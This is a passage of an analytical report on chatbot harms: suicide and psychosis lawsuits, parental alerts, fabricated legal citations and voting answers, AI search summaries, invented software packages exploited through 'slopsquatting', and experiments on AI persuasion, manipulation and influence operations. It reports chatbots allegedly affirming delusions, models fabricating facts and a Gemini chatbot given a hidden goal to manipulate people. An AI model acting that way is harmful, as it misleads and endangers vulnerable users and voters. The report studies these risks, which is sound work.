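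The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists *Raine v. OpenAI* among the 12 cases that a San Francisco court combined into a single proceeding in February 2026. By 1 December there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* describes the litigation as ongoing. Coordinating the cases saves time on shared questions but doesn't decide whether the claims are true. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asks people to reserve judgment because early filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

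In a recent case, the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, say that he asked ChatGPT about Stoic philosophy in January 2026 and that over three months it led him towards nihilism and a favourable view of death. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports their claim that he asked directly about ending his life 23 days before he died, and that nobody alerted them. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes two other suits from the same month, which allege that months of conversation caused psychosis in adults. If these accounts are accurate, the harm could have built up through a series of agreeable replies, without any planning.

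Courts have so far ruled mainly on preliminary questions. In April 2026, a federal judge ruled on a suit alleging that ChatGPT fed Stein-Erik Soelberg's delusions before he killed his mother and himself. The judge decided only that the suit could continue alongside a related case in state court, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. An earlier case against another chatbot company, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, settled before the court reached the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*.

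Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot is a product. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service, and if courts agree, the families may be unable to use product liability law (National Law Review, *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived*, 2026). In suits over a mass shooting in Canada, the company also argues that it doesn't have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about threats (Field, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*, 2026). Causation may be the hardest part for the families, because a chat log that proves what the chatbot wrote can't prove what the user would have done without it.

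### Alerts, age limits and companion laws

Several safeguards are meant to involve another person. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and in August 2026 it began rolling out ChatGPT for Teens, which switches on automatically when the system estimates a user is under 18. Parents who have linked their accounts are supposed to get an alert if their child seems to be in danger.

The charity Common Sense Media tested more than a dozen accounts and found that alerts about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders often came late or not at all. OpenAI replied that linking accounts can take hours and that much of the testing may have finished too early. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and none of those produced a timely alert, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). A test this small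 can't establish a failure rate, but an alert that takes hours to start working could come too late for a child in crisis.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults nominate a friend or relative for the company to contact. Trained staff and software both review cases, which should reduce false alarms. But the feature is optional, and people who hide their distress from everyone they know may be the least likely to sign up.

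Laws on companion chatbots, which offer friendship or romance, have mostly required warnings and crisis procedures. California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If operators know a user is a child, they must also remind the child at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and to take a break.

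A three-hour reminder would rarely appear if children used companion apps the way they use ChatGPT. OpenAI says that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average and that fewer than 2% ever chat for more than three hours without stopping. Companion apps may well hold their attention for longer. OpenAI also reports that in nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the teenager stopped or took a break within five minutes. This doesn't show whether the reminder worked, because we don't know how many would have stopped anyway.

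Other measures target what the chatbot says. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general demanded that developers add safeguards against sycophantic and delusional replies. Character.AI has announced an end to open-ended roleplay for under-18s. Moore and colleagues want general-purpose chatbots to stop claiming to be sentient or expressing love for users. A developer can check compliance with such a rule one message at a time, but the rule would not prevent a chatbot from agreeing with a delusion in a neutral tone.

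### Whether chatbots help more people than they harm

Many people who confide in a chatbot would otherwise have nobody to talk to. The psychologist Vaile Wright told Hawaii Public Radio that chatbots are free, available at three in the morning and don't judge. Lawsuits and support groups record the people chatbots failed, but those who felt better after a conversation leave no record, so the known cases can't show the balance between benefit and harm.

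There is some evidence that chatbots can help. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders who used a therapy chatbot improved more than those on a waiting list. They also cite an earlier test, by Moore and others, in which chatbots expressed stigma towards people with mental illness and sometimes encouraged delusions. Both findings could be true of the same system. The waiting list is a reasonable comparison for people who can't get treatment, but the trial used a chatbot designed for therapy, and most people use general ones.

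Average outcomes can also improve while a few people are severely harmed. If a chatbot slightly relieved depression in 10,000 people but contributed to one death, a trial with a few hundred participants would almost certainly show only the benefit.

To settle the question, researchers would have to randomly assign people without access to care to either an ordinary chatbot or a realistic alternative, such as a helpline and regular calls from a volunteer. They would then have to track emergencies as well as mood in both groups for at least several months. Suppose 1% of the people given the alternative had a psychiatric emergency within a year, and the chatbot raised or lowered that rate by a fifth. By the usual statistical standard, the trial would need about 35,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the decrease, and about 43,000 for the same chance of detecting the increase.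 Researchers would also find it hard to keep the comparison group from using chatbots, since anyone can open one on a phone.

A more practical test would use the updates that developers already make. A company could give a new safeguard to a randomly chosen half of its users a few weeks before the other half and compare the two groups' outcomes. This would show whether the safeguard prevents harm, though not whether people would be better off without chatbots. The company would need to find out about hospital admissions and deaths without handing over users' private conversations, and it might be reluctant to collect evidence that families could use in court.

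## Fabricated content that people rely on

Someone in a crisis may have nobody to check a chatbot's reply, but a lawyer can look up a suggested court case in a few minutes, and a voter can find the registration deadline on an official website. Fabricated content causes harm when they rely on it without checking. The model needs a planning depth of only one, since a single invented name or date is enough to cause that harm.

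### Why models invent things

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

A model can learn to spell because spelling has patterns, but it can't work out Kalai's birthday from other people's birthdays. Suppose a model had to sort statements, half of them true and half false, into valid and invalid. The paper shows that the model's rate of false statements when writing freely is at least roughly twice its error rate at this sorting. The model can only guess about birthdays it has never seen, so it sorts half of them wrong, and nearly every such birthday it writes will be false.

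A language model tends to make errors about facts that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, the model can be expected to invent at least 20% of the birthdays it gives. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proved an earlier version of this result.

The proof concerns models that have only learned to imitate text. Even for them, fabrication isn't inevitable, because a model that answers "I don't know" to every question never fabricates anything. Why, then, doesn't post-training teach models to say "I don't know" more often?

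Kalai and colleagues blame fabrication on the way language models are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore averages 0.1 points by guessing and zero by admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues want the leading tests to penalize wrong answers, because developers train models to do well on those tests. Current scoring does reward guessing, but their argument doesn't establish how much fabrication this causes.

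### Why a better model can let more errors through

Fabricated content usually looks credible. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes early tests in which fake academic references always named real journals and were more likely than genuine ones to include a link (18% versus 5%).

Checking also takes time, and *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports that lawyers caught with fake citations often say they had no time to check. That time is harder to justify when fakes are rare. If each lookup takes five minutes, a reader who checks every citation finds a fake about every 50 minutes when one in ten is fake, but when one in fifty is fake, finding one takes more than four hours, nearly all spent confirming real citations.

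The errors that get through are

uncaught errors = error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

Suppose a model makes errors in 10% of its answers and users catch 90% of them. Then 1.0% of answers contain an error that nobody catches. Now suppose a better model makes errors in 2% of its answers, but its users check less carefully and catch 30% of them. The share of answers with an uncaught error rises to 1.4%. Users of the better model would have to catch half of its errors to keep that share at 1.0%.

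The catch rates in this example are made up, and nobody has measured how quickly checking declines as models improve. People seem to overestimate how much they check. The same paper on reference hallucinations cites a survey of researchers in which 87% said they always verified AI-generated citations, yet 42% copied reference entries without checking them. Search summaries also discourage checking. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites a randomised experiment in which Google's AI summaries cut clicks on ordinary search results by 38%.

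### Fake cases in court

Courts are the best place to study this problem because judges write down what went wrong. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the claimant's two lawyers used ChatGPT to oppose an airline's attempt to have an injury claim dismissed, and cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the judge and the airline's lawyers questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers handed in copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin.

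The judge attached one of the fake decisions to his ruling as a warning. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, then briefly included the fake decision's full text, with links to other fake cases.

The programmer Simon Willison thought at the time that the story would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake. Willison (2025) called that prediction naive two years later, when Charlotin's database had reached 116 cases. By 10 October 2026 the database listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them American.

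Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database in October 2026 and counted the American decisions involving lawyers. There were 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 so far in 2026. At that pace, 2026 will end with about 465, more than twice the 2025 total. People who represent themselves account for more American entries than lawyers do, 885 to 587. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) suggests they may also get more invented law, because they describe their claims in everyday words and a model may build on their misunderstandings.

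The total of 2,184 in Charlotin's database is a count of decisions, not of punished lawyers. Of 50 consecutive entries for 13 to 26 January 2026, 30 involve people representing themselves, 18 involve lawyers, and the other two involve a prosecutor and a judge. Of the same 50, 18 record a warning and only four record a fine or an order to pay costs. One Maryland lawsuit appears twice on the same day under different spellings.

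The list also leaves out fakes that nobody noticed and those that a judge ignored without comment. Fakes that changed the result of a case would be the most harmful, but they are the least likely to be listed, because every entry is a fake that someone eventually caught.

### More errors, more users or more detection

The number of decisions involving American lawyers rose almost fifteenfold between 2024 and 2025. This could have happened because lawyers wrote more filings with AI, because a larger share of those filings contained fakes, or because courts noticed and reported more of the fakes. If AI drafting tripled and courts became five times as likely to report a fake, the count would rise fifteenfold even if AI-written filings were no more likely to contain one.

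To measure how often models produce fake legal citations, Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT, and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as fake if the case didn't exist or the name belonged to a different case. About 25% of citations were fake with early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% with the best GPT-4o model of mid-2024, and 6.57% with GPT-5.1, from late 2025.

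If errors are independent, a brief with ten citations has about a 49% chance of containing at least one fake at GPT-5.1's rate and a 12% chance at GPT-4o's. Less checking can easily cancel out the gain from a better model. A lawyer who caught 95% of GPT-3.5's fakes but none of GPT-4o's would have filed about as many fakes per citation with either model (1.25% and 1.23%).

The error rate rose only about fivefold even from the best GPT-4o model to GPT-5.1, which arrived too late to affect most of the 2025 filings. Growing use and better detection therefore probably explain most of the increase in court decisions. Detection has improved. In a Kansas case where the court hadn't established whether a filing contained fakes, Charlotin's checking software found at least two.

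*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports an audit of 17,842 papers from three language-technology conferences. The share with invented references rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. The audit checked both years' papers retrospectively, so better detection can't explain the rise if it applied the same checks to both years. A similar audit of randomly chosen court filings would settle much of the question for law.

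GPT-5.1 is now a year old, and newer models may do better. But newer models also tend to cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check. The typical case cited by GPT-3.5 had more than 500 citations, compared with as few as 105 for GPT-4o.

Specialised legal tools look up real documents before answering, and some vendors advertised them as free of hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues found that the tools still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. Their 2025 study compared the tools with GPT-4, so it is weak evidence about today's versions. It also defined hallucination more broadly than Liu and colleagues did, which makes the two sets of rates hard to compare. Lawyers still get into trouble with these tools. In April 2026, a federal appeals court dealt with a lawyer who had used Westlaw's CoCounsel.

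### Wrong answers about voting

Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to check each other's filings for fake citations, but nobody has a similar reason to check what a chatbot tells a voter. The voter may learn of a mistake only after the deadline has passed.

The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots before the American midterm elections (NPR, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, 2026). In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained an error that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. When asked about a congressional district in Michigan, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

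Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, because part of the test used an interface meant for developers. The nonprofit said its own comparison with the ordinary website gave similar results. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

A second test, ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), rated 12% of answers inaccurate or outdated, close to the 13.9% in the first. Its broader figure of 29% also counts answers that were only incomplete or unclear. Two answers, both from Meta's Muse Spark, gave the wrong date for election day.

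Results from other tests differ more because the tests used different kinds of questions. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports factual errors in nearly 36% of answers about elections, but that test covered more than how to vote. In early 2024, election officials and researchers at a workshop rated more than half of chatbots' answers inaccurate, according to AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024). Chatbots have probably improved since then, but the two tests used different questions and raters.

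None of these tests measured how many people lost their vote. A wrong registration deadline doesn't harm someone who has already registered, and many people will have seen the right date elsewhere. Those most at risk are presumably new voters who ask once, close to the deadline, and don't check the answer.

### Search summaries

Google puts AI Overviews above its search results whether or not users ask for them, unlike a chatbot, which people choose to open. AI Overviews reach 2.5 billion people a month, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026).

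The New York Times' *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* reports a test by the startup Oumi, which ran 4,326 factual questions through Google twice. After Google upgraded the underlying model, the answers were more accurate but harder to check.

| | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overview gave the correct answer | 85% | 91% |
| Correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support | 37% | 56% |
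| Overview was both correct and fully supported | about 54% | 39% |

Google objected that the questions came from a flawed benchmark and didn't resemble real searches. Oumi replied that Google's models score within about three percentage points on a corrected version of the benchmark. That addresses the benchmark's errors but not the complaint about real searches. Oumi also used AI models to grade the answers and checked only a small sample by hand.

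The newspaper's most quoted figure, tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, assumes that every Google search produces an Overview. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is 51 million. When Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches in spring 2026, only 13.7% produced an Overview, which would reduce the total to about 7 million an hour. This figure is still rough, because about half of the trending searches were about sport, and searches phrased as questions produced an Overview 64.7% of the time. Oumi's questions were also deliberately hard, so the error rate for ordinary searches may be lower.

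Xu and colleagues also broke the Overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages cited. Of these claims, 11.0% lacked support, mostly because the cited pages never mentioned the point, though such claims could still be true. The cited pages directly contradicted 2.7% of claims, or about one for every three Overviews.

Most of these errors probably matter little. For example, one Overview in Oumi's test gave the wrong year for the opening of the Bob Marley museum. The danger comes from the small share of searches where people act on the answer, such as searches about health. Nobody has measured how often doing so harms them.

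### Invented software packages

Programmers build software partly from packages, ready-made pieces of code that they download from public registries. Language models that write code sometimes name packages that don't exist. This is harmless while the name is unregistered, because the download fails and the programmer notices. But an attacker can register the invented name and upload malicious code under it, so that the download succeeds and delivers the attacker's code. This is known as slopsquatting.

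The attacker has to collect invented names, register them and wait for the model to get just one name wrong. Registration is free, and *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) puts the cost of collecting names on the scale of its study at about $1,160.

Churilov gave five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 about 40,000 programming tasks each. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named didn't exist. A 2024 study using the same tasks found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The best open model now does about as well as the commercial ones, which have hardly improved. Small models that people run on their own computers still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that two small DeepSeek models invented 10% to 49% of packages, depending on the model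 and programming language.

All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 software package names. An attacker who registers one of these names could deceive users of several companies' products at once, although package registries block some names.

Attackers don't seem to be doing this much yet. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 appeared in the registries within about six months. Churilov identified malware in only one, though he didn't inspect the code of most of the others. He had accidentally made his list of shared names public, but this didn't noticeably increase registrations. However, the models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware in the past. It is unknown how many programmers have installed a malicious package this way.

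### Automatic checking

A simple check for whether a package exists won't catch slopsquatting, because the attacker has already registered the package name that a model invented. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, therefore add a second test of whether a package looks suspicious, based on its name and registry details. Code produced with their system was free of invented packages in 76% of runs on prompts that included deliberate traps.

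Legal citations are harder to check. Liu and colleagues put errors into excerpts from real briefs and had GPT-5 search legal databases for each citation. It found 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score, which also penalises false alarms, was only 55.0%. These figures imply that about three in five of its warnings were false. In ordinary briefs, where fakes are rarer, the proportion of false warnings would probably be higher, and a busy lawyer might start ignoring them all.

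The checker reliably spotted cases that don't exist but caught only 52.8% of wrong page numbers. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that in 933 of the 2,203 matters then in Charlotin's database, somebody had cited a real source for something it doesn't support. A program that only confirms that a case exists would miss all of these errors.

GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps to check an excerpt, whereas inventing a citation takes one. Making models better at long tasks may therefore help people check content more than it adds to fabrication. But checking also requires access to the documents, and people without lawyers often can't afford the commercial databases.

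### Verification duties and sanctions

In May 2026, Florida's supreme court changed its rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. California's state bar has proposed a similar rule. eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026) notes that the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered requiring people to certify that a human had checked any AI-written text, but decided against it.

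These rules are too new for anyone to know whether they work. American lawyers were already responsible for what they sign, so a certificate is mainly a reminder, and a lawyer in a hurry can sign it without checking anything. An order in one Montana case demanded more, requiring the litigant to file a paper copy of every source cited, which is hard to do without finding the source. Even this isn't foolproof, since the lawyers in *Mata* handed in copies that ChatGPT had made up.

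Sanctions have not stopped the growth, and some judges have said that lighter ones failed to deter anyone. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found 158 with a payment of more than a dollar, and the median was $3,000. Suppose checking a brief takes two hours that the lawyer could otherwise bill at $300 each. With a $3,000 fine, skipping the check would lose more money on average than it saved only if the chance of being fined were above 20%. Some penalties are far heavier. In June 2026, the Ninth Circuit suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months. Growth alone doesn't prove that sanctions are useless, because there might have been even more fakes without them.

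Sanctions also can't deter people who don't know that their AI tool invents cases. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, looked at 114 American cases involving lawyers and found that many of the lawyers had not understood this. About 90% of the firms were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers, so there was often no colleague to check the filing.

### Models that decline to answer

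The most direct remedy is a model that indicates when it has no answer. Demir tested this with passages from court opinions that each cited a case. The model had to pick from a list what the cited case had decided, or answer that none of the options was right. In 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, Demir had replaced the right option with a similar one from another case.

| Model | Picked an option when none was right | Answered "none" when the right option was listed |
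|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | under 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | under 8% |
| Jev | 30.1% | 26.2% |

Jev is a decision model, which gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. It was the most cautious of the ten models tested, but it still picked an option in almost a third of the cases where none was right. It also declined about a quarter of the questions whose answer was on the list. The number of wrong citations halved when the best text-writing model's answer was accepted only if a decision model agreed, though this sent more questions to a person. Most of the text-writing models were small, cheap and run on low reasoning settings, so the strongest models might do better.

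Whether the extra caution is worthwhile depends on how the system is used. It makes sense for a lawyer to look up several more cases to avoid filing a fake one. But a search engine that refused a quarter of the questions it could answer would probably lose users to one that guessed. Kalai and colleagues describe the same incentive to guess in test scores.

When asked for a voting date, a chatbot can link to the election office instead of answering from memory. The States United Democracy Center found that chatbots' answers had become more accurate but often failed to direct voters to official sources. A link is less convenient than a date, but election officials can update their page when a deadline changes.

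## Mass influence messaging

Mass influence messaging is deliberate, unlike a chatbot's mistake in telling a voter the wrong deadline. Some of it is ordinary campaigning. In a covert influence operation, the operator also hides who is behind the messages.

A single message, such as a post or a text, only needs a reader. A conversation lets the model answer objections, but the other person has to write back. Flooding means publishing enough material to crowd a platform's comment sections or the web pages that chatbots search to answer questions. None of these needs a planning depth much above one, since even flooding only repeats a message many times, with people or simple scripts running the accounts.

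### How experiments measure persuasion

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, point out that how persuasive people find a message rarely matches how much it changes their opinions. Researchers therefore measure persuasion by random assignment. Suppose 2,000 people rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. A random half then talk to a chatbot that argues for the policy, while the other half, the control group, chat about something neutral. If the first group then averages 60 and the control group 50, the chatbot's effect is 10 points.

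That result could mean that everyone moved by ten points or that one person in five moved by fifty. Some studies instead report the share of people who support the policy, and percentage points of that kind aren't comparable with points on the 0–100 scale.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025) reports the largest experiments of this type. In them, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants could leave after two turns, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers also used AI to extract and check 466,769 factual claims the models made. On a sample of messages, the AI's accuracy scores agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

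### What makes a chatbot persuasive

| Change | Added effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Choosing each reply with a persuasion score (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Choosing each reply with a persuasion score (commercial models) | 0.6 |
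| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

Several of these changes are large compared with the average effect across all conditions, which was 9.4 points. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size and differed only in their post-training. OpenAI presumably wasn't trying to make the newer one better at politics.

Hackenburg and colleagues also post-trained models specifically to persuade. Training them to copy the most successful earlier conversations did not help significantly, but adding a reward model made them more persuasive. The reward model was a second model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and the reward model picked the most promising one. This method raised the average opinion shift produced by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points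 to about 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A model of that size can run on a laptop, where no company can enforce safeguards.

The small model only had to write a dozen replies, one of which was good, and did not have to plan the conversation. The reward model may still give higher scores to replies whose benefits appear several turns later, because it was trained on conversations whose outcomes were known. In that case, past data partly replaced planning.

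Model size matters even less for single messages. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested 720 messages from 24 models on 25,982 people. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Their small advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, which leaves little room for improvement once a model can do both.

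Personal information never added more than one point in the 2025 experiments. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) had already found no significant benefit from targeting in three earlier trials. This is surprising because personal details nearly doubled the click rate in the phishing results. The reason may be that a phishing email has to look meant for the recipient, whereas an argument about rail fares can work on almost anyone.

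### Many claims, some of them false

Telling models to use facts and evidence raised their persuasive effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, a larger increase than telling them to use stories or appeal to the person's moral values. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation across all conditions, and 75% among models post-trained by their developers.

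*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, tested models against 56 elite competitive debaters. The debaters included four world champions and were paid to prepare. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the models moved them by 4.6 points more. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the models were held to human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had been coached on how the AI had beaten them. The models' advantage therefore seems to come from volume within a single conversation. However, the restriction changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so it can't show that the claims alone made the difference.

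Telling a model to use information doesn't always make it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave newer models the same instruction to use information. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive, but it cut GPT-5's effect on the share of people who sided with the chatbot from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. Their analysis of 4,790 conversations found no link between citing sources or numbers and changing minds. An operator would have to test each model to see whether the instruction helps, which is inexpensive.

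In the 2025 experiments, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the most persuasive settings were less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. The most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training had a persuasive effect of 15.9 points. In these, the chatbot made 22.1 claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in an average condition.

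The false claims were probably a by-product, since telling a large Llama model to make things up made it less accurate but no more persuasive. The people talking to the models were poor at catching errors. In the experiment with debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05).

### How long the effect lasts

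About 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the study with debaters, the models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. These lasting effects are evidence that participants were not merely telling researchers what they wanted to hear.

An operator who wants to influence a vote would therefore do better to talk to people in the last few weeks before it, or to talk to them repeatedly, though it isn't known whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

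### Getting people to act

Changing a vote or a donation matters more than changing a survey answer. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people to sign real petitions. They counted a signature only if the person went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. Conversations averaging seven minutes raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

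The conditions that changed opinions most didn't produce the most signatures. The instruction to use facts about the issue was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, at 16.2 points, and a mixture of all the strategies was the most effective, at 23.7. The first study compared only 15 conditions and the second only eight, so a moderate link between opinions and actions could still exist.

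The extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause. For a campaign with many passive sympathisers, it is therefore easier to get people to act than to change their minds. But signing a petition takes a minute, and the results may not carry over to voting.

### Manipulation and whether it works

These experiments don't show whether the models persuaded people fairly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) studied manipulation, defined as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. Its nine studies involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Google also used the studies' methods in its safety evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro.

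Each participant considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. One group talked to a Gemini 3 Pro chatbot with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. A second group's chatbot had the same kind of goal but was told not to deceive. A third group read cards that argued for one side.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies from the chatbot instructed to use manipulative tactics contained one, compared with 8.8% from the chatbot without those instructions. Yet the two chatbots were equally effective at changing beliefs about policy and collecting petition signatures, and both generally did better than the cards. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, while attacks on other groups were associated with more. These are only correlations, and a chatbot may appeal to fear when someone is already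 resisting.

The pattern was less clear elsewhere. The manipulative chatbot strengthened more people's existing views about investments and reversed more people's preferences about supplements. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two. A developer who counts manipulative replies therefore learns how often a model misbehaves, but not how many people it will influence, and a model trained to avoid manipulation may remain just as persuasive.

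### The cost of a persuaded voter

Experiments pay people to take part, but an operator first has to get their attention. The number of people persuaded is roughly

people reached × share who engage × effect on those who engage

Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of persuading voters with a chatbot. In their earlier experiments, a chatbot raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points immediately and five points a month later, about as much as a video did. They then bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat. The advertisements cost $199.74 and led to 55 conversations, or $3.68 each including computing costs. If one conversation in 20 has a lasting effect, each persuaded voter costs $74. Paying people $1 to chat reduced this to $53, and recruiting them through a survey company reduced it to $48. They estimated that ordinary video advertising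 costs $100 per persuaded voter.

Chen and colleagues made two choices that favour the chatbot in this comparison, and they acknowledge both. They assumed that video's real-world effect is only 1% of its effect in their experiment, the lowest estimate from 12 experts they consulted. The median estimate was 14%, which would lower the cost of video to about $7. They didn't discount the chatbot's effect at all, although people who answer an advertisement may be harder to persuade than paid participants. A "persuaded voter" here is someone who gives a different answer about one policy, so changing a vote would presumably cost more.

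Newer models make chatbots more competitive. In Chen and colleagues' 2026 experiments, models raised support for the same immigration policy by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. If the lasting effect also grew by half, the $74 would fall to about $49, still well above $7.

Reach may be a bigger obstacle than money, however. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, only 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, persuading the 500 voters who might swing a local election would cost about $37,000, a modest sum for a campaign. But the advertisement would have to reach 1.1 million people, far more than live in most local districts.

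A less persuasive format can change opinions more in total if enough people engage with it. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations with a chatbot were 41% to 52% more persuasive than single messages. A message would therefore have the same total effect if about one and a half times as many people read it as talked to the chatbot. If 0.9% of people who see an advertisement for the chatbot go on to use it, a post shown to the same number of people would match its effect if about 1.3% of them read it properly.

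Whoever controls a popular chatbot has less trouble getting people's attention, because users are already talking to it. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI companies could gain political influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A hidden instruction in one widely used product could reach more people than any of the advertising above, but auditors or a whistleblower could discover the scheme by finding that one instruction.

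### What known operations have achieved

Most of the evidence on covert operations comes from AI companies that found operators among their own users. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably based in China. One wrote comments and made images blaming data centres for Americans' electricity bills. The other criticised American tariffs and technology policy, and its operators asked for large batches of short comments in a casual tone.

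The models did mostly simple tasks. People chose the themes, set up the accounts and decided where to post. ChatGPT wrote comments, edited images, tidied spreadsheets and supplied code to automate logins. It refused to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident.

Most of the posts got little or no visible engagement. OpenAI rated the activity Category One, the lowest of six levels on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. According to The Decoder, earlier operations that OpenAI disrupted did not get past Category Two, even though some used AI to write replies to their own posts. A few operators gave themselves away by accidentally posting the system's messages along with the text.

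OpenAI reports that the operations had almost no success, although it has a reason to exaggerate their success, since it uses data centres and one network spread false claims about its security. The more serious limitation is that a company can report only the operations it catches. An operator using an open model on private hardware leaves no record with OpenAI, and the most skilful operators are probably the least likely to appear in these reports.

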